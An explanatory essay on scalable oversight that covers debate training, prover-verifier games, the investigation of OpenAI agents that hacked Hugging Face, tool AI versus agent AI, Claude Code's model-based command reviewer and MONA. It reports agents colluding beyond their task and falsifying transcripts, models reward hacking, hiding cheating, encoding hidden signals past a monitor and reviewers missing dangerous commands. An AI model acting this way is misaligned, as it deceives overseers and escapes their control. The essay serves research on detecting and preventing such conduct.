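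Developers could also use debate in training, where a model can earn more reward by exploiting its judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When they also trained the model to criticize its own solutions, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers instead.

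This worked only after the researchers limited the criticism to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They acknowledge that the limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a real flaw clearly. In a debate about a million steps of reasoning, 150 words might be enough to point to a wrong step but not to explain why it matters.

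### Training for solutions that people can check

Another approach is to train the system to write reasoning in which faults are easy to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on primary-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility* reports that people given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model.

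To prevent this, the researchers trained two models against each other in rounds. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, then trained a much larger prover to write solutions that the verifier would rate as correct. The prover was rewarded for doing this with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In the next round, a new verifier trained on solutions from both roles, so the prover needed subtler mistakes to get incorrect solutions rated as correct.

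By the end of this training, people could judge the model's helpful solutions as well as they could judge its solutions beforehand, and the model was much more accurate. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, but failed when it had used a ten-thousandth as much or the same amount.

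Solutions written to be easy for a small model to check were also easier for people to check, which was encouraging. However, the method trains for legibility rather than faithfulness, so a solution that is easy to check may not show how the model found it. The researchers also knew the correct answer to every problem, whereas a hospital deciding how much amoxicillin to buy doesn't know the right amount.

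A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. One learns only to solve problems. The other, the translator, turns each solution into a form that a weaker model can check. The experiments suggest that this can improve legibility without lowering accuracy, but the researchers have not yet measured the improvement with human readers.

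Translation might help the pharmacist by replacing a million steps with a short argument for the purchase. But if that argument contained a mistake, the pharmacist would not know whether the mistake came from the original reasoning or from the translator.

### 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later. OpenAI then invited outside researchers, two from METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and one from Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done and why. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and described their methods in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning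 and collaboration* (2026).

There were about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared message board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if the average were only one million, a person reading all the transcripts at 238 words a minute would need almost eight years without a break.

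The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000. They ran 12 searches over the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or trying to warn a human. For each stretch of text, Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up the findings. The investigators themselves read many of the messages, along with selected parts of the transcripts. The agents' analysis came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of it.

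To find out whether transcripts were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an agent search for the transcript each one came from. An early version of this test showed that their first set of about 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, and OpenAI supplied about 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first. In the final test, the agent found the exact action behind 93 messages and the probable author of six others. The investigators concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the message board's activity, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

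They established the main events. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated through the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of Sol. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test in which many tasks were impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

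Conclusions about what the agents did not do are weaker. The search for attempts to warn a human found three to six agents that briefly considered it and none that did it. But another search missed several cases of the behaviour it was looking for, so this one may have missed some too. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications found were all small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

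Sol made other mistakes. One Sol agent left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable. The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI.

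They also could not run experiments on the research model, such as changing a message to see whether an agent would still join the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that nobody examined the model's activations either, as far as the published reports show. The account of the agents' motives therefore depends mainly on what the agents wrote. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

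The most serious objection is to using a model involved in the incident as the reader. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that relying on one would be "laughably unacceptable" if such models really were scheming together. The investigators acknowledge the problem. They didn't notice Sol lying to them, but are not confident that they would have. Investigators could use a model from another company, which would have had no part in the attack, though it might make some of the same mistakes. They could also add transcripts with known misbehaviour to the set and count how many the AI reader reports.

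## Tool AI: plans that people can reject

If the OpenAI agents had needed a person's approval before acting, somebody could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face without reading millions of tokens of reasoning. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI should always work this way. The system would compute a plan and display it, and a person would decide whether to carry it out. He called such a system a tool, and one that carries out its own plans an agent.

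### A planner that stops at the report

The proposal was part of a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* uses Google Maps as its main example. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

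According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with the action's likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. A tool might misunderstand the request and rank the wrong action first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery, because nothing in the program instructs it to bring the outcome about.

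Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed a sketch of such a program by email the year before. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a supporter of the institute. In words, the program does the following:

1. Turn the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score that outcome, and keep the action if its score is the highest so far.
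4. Report the best action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

Suppose a hospital manager wants fewer pneumonia admissions this winter. The program gives 55 points to hiring nurses and 70 to vaccinating people in care homes, so it displays the vaccination plan, with its cost and a forecast of 40 fewer admissions by January. If the cost is too high, the manager adds a budget limit and runs the program again. The same program would be an agent if it carried out the plan in step 4 instead of reporting it.

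Karnofsky thought only the prediction step needed abilities that people and computers didn't yet have. He expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, because nearly all existing software could run as one.

### Deep Blue's reason for moving a pawn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He argued that no program can try every possible action when searching for a plan, and that even a route planner skips most routes. On harder problems, the plan depends on which ideas the search can easily produce as well as on how it scores them. The manager could therefore know the scoring rule exactly and still not know what kind of plan to expect.

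A planner that outperforms people may also have to do original research. Yudkowsky says that finding a method to solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves took 30 years of mathematics and programming. A planner that could do this alone would have to invent and run new programs, which would make it much less predictable than a route planner.

Reporting the reasons for a plan is also difficult. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, might recommend a pawn move and warn that any other move loses. Its true reason is a tree of billions of possible positions, with scores at the ends of the branches. Reading one billion of them at three seconds each would take 95 years. A report could instead say "The pawn protects your king," which is much easier to read but is not how Deep Blue chose the move.

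Readers cannot check some claims, even short ones. In Yudkowsky's example, the planner reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. People who read the sequence cannot work out for themselves whether the protein will fold into the predicted shape.

Requiring plans to be understandable is an obvious remedy, but it makes the program optimise what the reader believes. The program has to predict what the reader will believe after each possible explanation, then choose the explanation with the best result. Suppose the vaccination plan would take nurses away from the emergency department. The program predicts that 60% of managers would approve the plan if the description put this first, and 90% if it put it in a footnote. A program that scores descriptions by approval will choose the footnote, even though nobody told it to hide anything.

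Scoring descriptions by accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem, because a prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. Yudkowsky adapts an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner answers that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient commits suicide. The prediction proves accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment costs nothing. If the program instead scores descriptions by how good the eventual outcome is, it can score a false description above a true one because the false one leads to a better outcome.

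Yudkowsky argued that turning the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a safe program requires much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He did not argue that any of these failures was certain.

### Fixed displays and weaker reviewers

The argument about belief applies only if the program chooses its explanation based on how it will affect the reader. Google Maps doesn't do this, since it draws every route the same way, whoever is looking. Several commenters on the exchange made this point, and argued that a tool would normally choose a plan separately from how to present it. A program would also have to take the effect of its own report into account to make a self-fulfilling prediction.

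This is a good answer for a program like the one in Karnofsky's sketch. It is less convincing for a language model trained on people's ratings, because such a model may learn to persuade (see the section on AlphaZero). A fixed display avoids this problem but may be much harder to understand.

Another commenter replied that a tool could be transparent by design, with knowledge that people can read and reasoning steps they can follow. Cyc and MYCIN show that this is possible. Neither came close to the general ability Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were discussing, so they don't show whether a very capable planner could be built this way.

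The same commenter suggested that weaker AI systems could help with the review. People would monitor a system they understand, which would monitor a more capable one, and so on. Errors can accumulate along this chain, but the reviewers don't need to be as capable as the planner if checking a plan is easier than producing it.

Deep Blue's tree is also less of an obstacle than its size suggests. A player who doubts the pawn move can try a different one and see how the program beats it, which may take only a few moves. This answers the player's question, though it doesn't explain the whole decision. Similarly, a laboratory can make the protein and test it, but neither method helps much with a plan that has to work the first time.

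### From tools to agents

Karnofsky partly changed his mind within a few years. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning may make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and that deep learning makes transparency very hard to achieve. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that the approach would be infeasible.

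The first popular chatbots partly supported both sides. As Karnofsky had expected, they had broad abilities and mostly just wrote text for a person to use. But they were not transparent, and they had no separate step that scored every action and reported the best one. They left the decision to a person but didn't show the reasons for a plan, which his proposal had also included.

The pessimists were right that people would not leave AI systems as tools. Tallinn had warned that a "trivial" extra program could turn the planner into an agent by repeatedly querying it and acting on the answers. He also predicted that competition would push developers to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky accepted that such pressure would exist, but worried more about someone using a tool to seize power. Companies now run driverless taxis, though he had considered connecting Google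 Maps to a car "neither easy nor tempting".

Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without permission, because getting human advice takes more effort than it is worth. A car, for example, adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* extends this argument and concludes that tools will be less intelligent and less economically valuable than agents. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a tool AI can find may be to use the AI as an agent, because the AI is one of its owner's most capable resources.

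*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the change to demand from customers and investors. It also describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers, and users reported that it then hid the cheating in other files. This counts against the hope that a helpful program would have no reason to mislead its user. But Claude learned its behaviour from rewards, so the example doesn't show that a program like the one Karnofsky sketched would do the same.

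### What a veto buys

Yudkowsky admitted he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain by having to approve an AI's suggestions. A simple calculation gives part of the answer.

Suppose the hospital's system proposes 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful. Reviewers reject 70% of the harmful plans and 5% of the good ones. They approve 30 harmful plans and 9,405 good ones, so about 0.3% of the approved plans are harmful, compared with 1% of the proposals. In general,

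harmful share of approved plans = *p*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)],

where *p* is the harmful share of the proposals, *h* is the fraction of harmful plans that reviewers reject, and *g* is the fraction of good plans that they reject.

If harmful plans look as good as the rest, *h* equals *g* and the answer is *p*. Reviewers who reject 5% of everything approve 95 harmful plans and 9,405 good ones, so 1% of approved plans are still harmful. Being stricter doesn't change this, because rejecting half of all plans at random would halve the number of good plans that go ahead as well as the number of harmful ones.

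Even the better reviewers in this example reject 495 good plans and only 70 harmful ones, so about seven out of eight rejections are unnecessary. A manager who looked back at these rejections might well conclude that the reviewers were too cautious.

The system's response to a rejection also matters. If it submits a harmful plan up to three times, describing it differently each time, and reviewers have an independent 70% chance of rejecting each submission, the chance that they approve it at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Reviewers therefore need to know what they have already rejected. Training the system on their decisions could cause a similar problem, because it would reward the system for harmful plans that reviewers fail to recognize.

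### How often people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can present a plan before it starts work, and in manual mode it displays a permission prompt before running many individual commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the permission prompts.

Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are careless. But a developer may see dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, and a single command reveals little about its purpose. A plan comes up less often and describes the whole task. The 39% suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them. It doesn't show how many harmful plans they catch, because a user might reject a plan just to get a different design.

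Anthropic directly tested whether people reject dangerous permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

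The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, though they knew somebody was evaluating them. The experiment covered single commands rather than plans. A comparable test of plan review would put a dangerous step into a plan and count how many people noticed.

If 1 command in 100 were dangerous, and people refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the rest, about 0.9% of the approved commands would be dangerous, only slightly less than the 1% without a veto.

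Many users also give up the chance to reject an agent's actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. The Decoder reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that people allow the agent more autonomy as they gain experience.

### Handing approval to another model

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second model reviews risky commands in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant confirmation requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the other 11% would still have gone through.

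In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer first runs each command through a fast filter that tends to block when in doubt. If the filter flags a command, the model examines it again, this time writing out its reasoning. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations, because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, including the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the reviewer worse at catching unauthorized actions.

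This design responds to Yudkowsky's concern by withholding explanations from the reviewer. Explanations therefore can't manipulate the reviewer, but the reviewer also can't learn anything from true ones.

In an early evaluation, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

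In the experiment with paid testers, a person checking alongside the model would have added little. People refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the model allowed, which would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused about 15% of the commands that the model blocked, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It still recommends that people review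 high-stakes changes themselves.

These results support the idea that a less capable AI can help review a stronger one, at least for commands whose danger is visible in the text. They don't show that a model can replace a reviewer who knows something the system doesn't. In the pregnancy example from the first section, a second model with the same incomplete record would have approved the doxycycline.

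### Training on approval of each step

A system can also learn to take early steps that get its later work approved. Suppose the hospital's system first writes the checklist for grading a treatment plan and then writes the plan. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a high grade for the plan also rewards the earlier choice of checklist, so the system may learn to write a checklist that is easy to satisfy, even if each step looks fine on its own.

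Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training adjusts each action to increase

reward now + expected later rewards,

while MONA adjusts it to increase

reward now + supervisor's approval.

The supervisor, which can be a person or another model, judges how useful the step is likely to be for the rest of the task. But the training doesn't reward a step for what actually happens later.

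For example, a thorough checklist might earn 0.8 for itself and lead to a plan that earns 0.6, while an easy checklist earns 0.7 and leads to a plan that earns 1.0. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours the easy checklist by 1.7 to 1.4. MONA counts only the checklist's own score, so it favours the thorough one by 0.8 to 0.7.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested something very similar with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better code.

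In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with more doubt. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing, and a person reading either summary alone would probably have missed the signal too. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality.

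The supervisor's approval of a step must not depend on the step's results. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it, the hidden signals returned. The model no longer had to coordinate with its future self, but it could still influence the copy. Supervisors therefore can't improve their judgment by trying each step and seeing how it turns out, which would otherwise be an attractive method.

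These experiments had only two steps. A third experiment, in a simple grid world, had more steps. The agent could block a camera with one box and then collect a reward twice for a task it was supposed to do once. It learned this trick when it was trained to maximize reward over enough future steps, but not when it was trained with MONA. All of these settings are far simpler than a modern agent's work.

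MONA also doesn't prevent harm done in a single step, so the steps have to be small enough for the supervisor to judge. The system can still gain by misleading the supervisor about the current step, which is Yudkowsky's problem again. Training for solutions that people can check might help, but it has its own drawbacks.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss pairing a weak supervisor with a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. In the loan example, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The supervisor would then approve the summary without learning why it was likely to succeed. Delegated approval therefore requires judging whether the method is acceptable, as well as forecasting whether it will work.

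The method probably also makes systems less capable. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no supervisor would have approved it in advance. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to justify the drawbacks. If the hospital used MONA, the system would be less likely to learn treatments that doctors can't understand, whether harmful or good.
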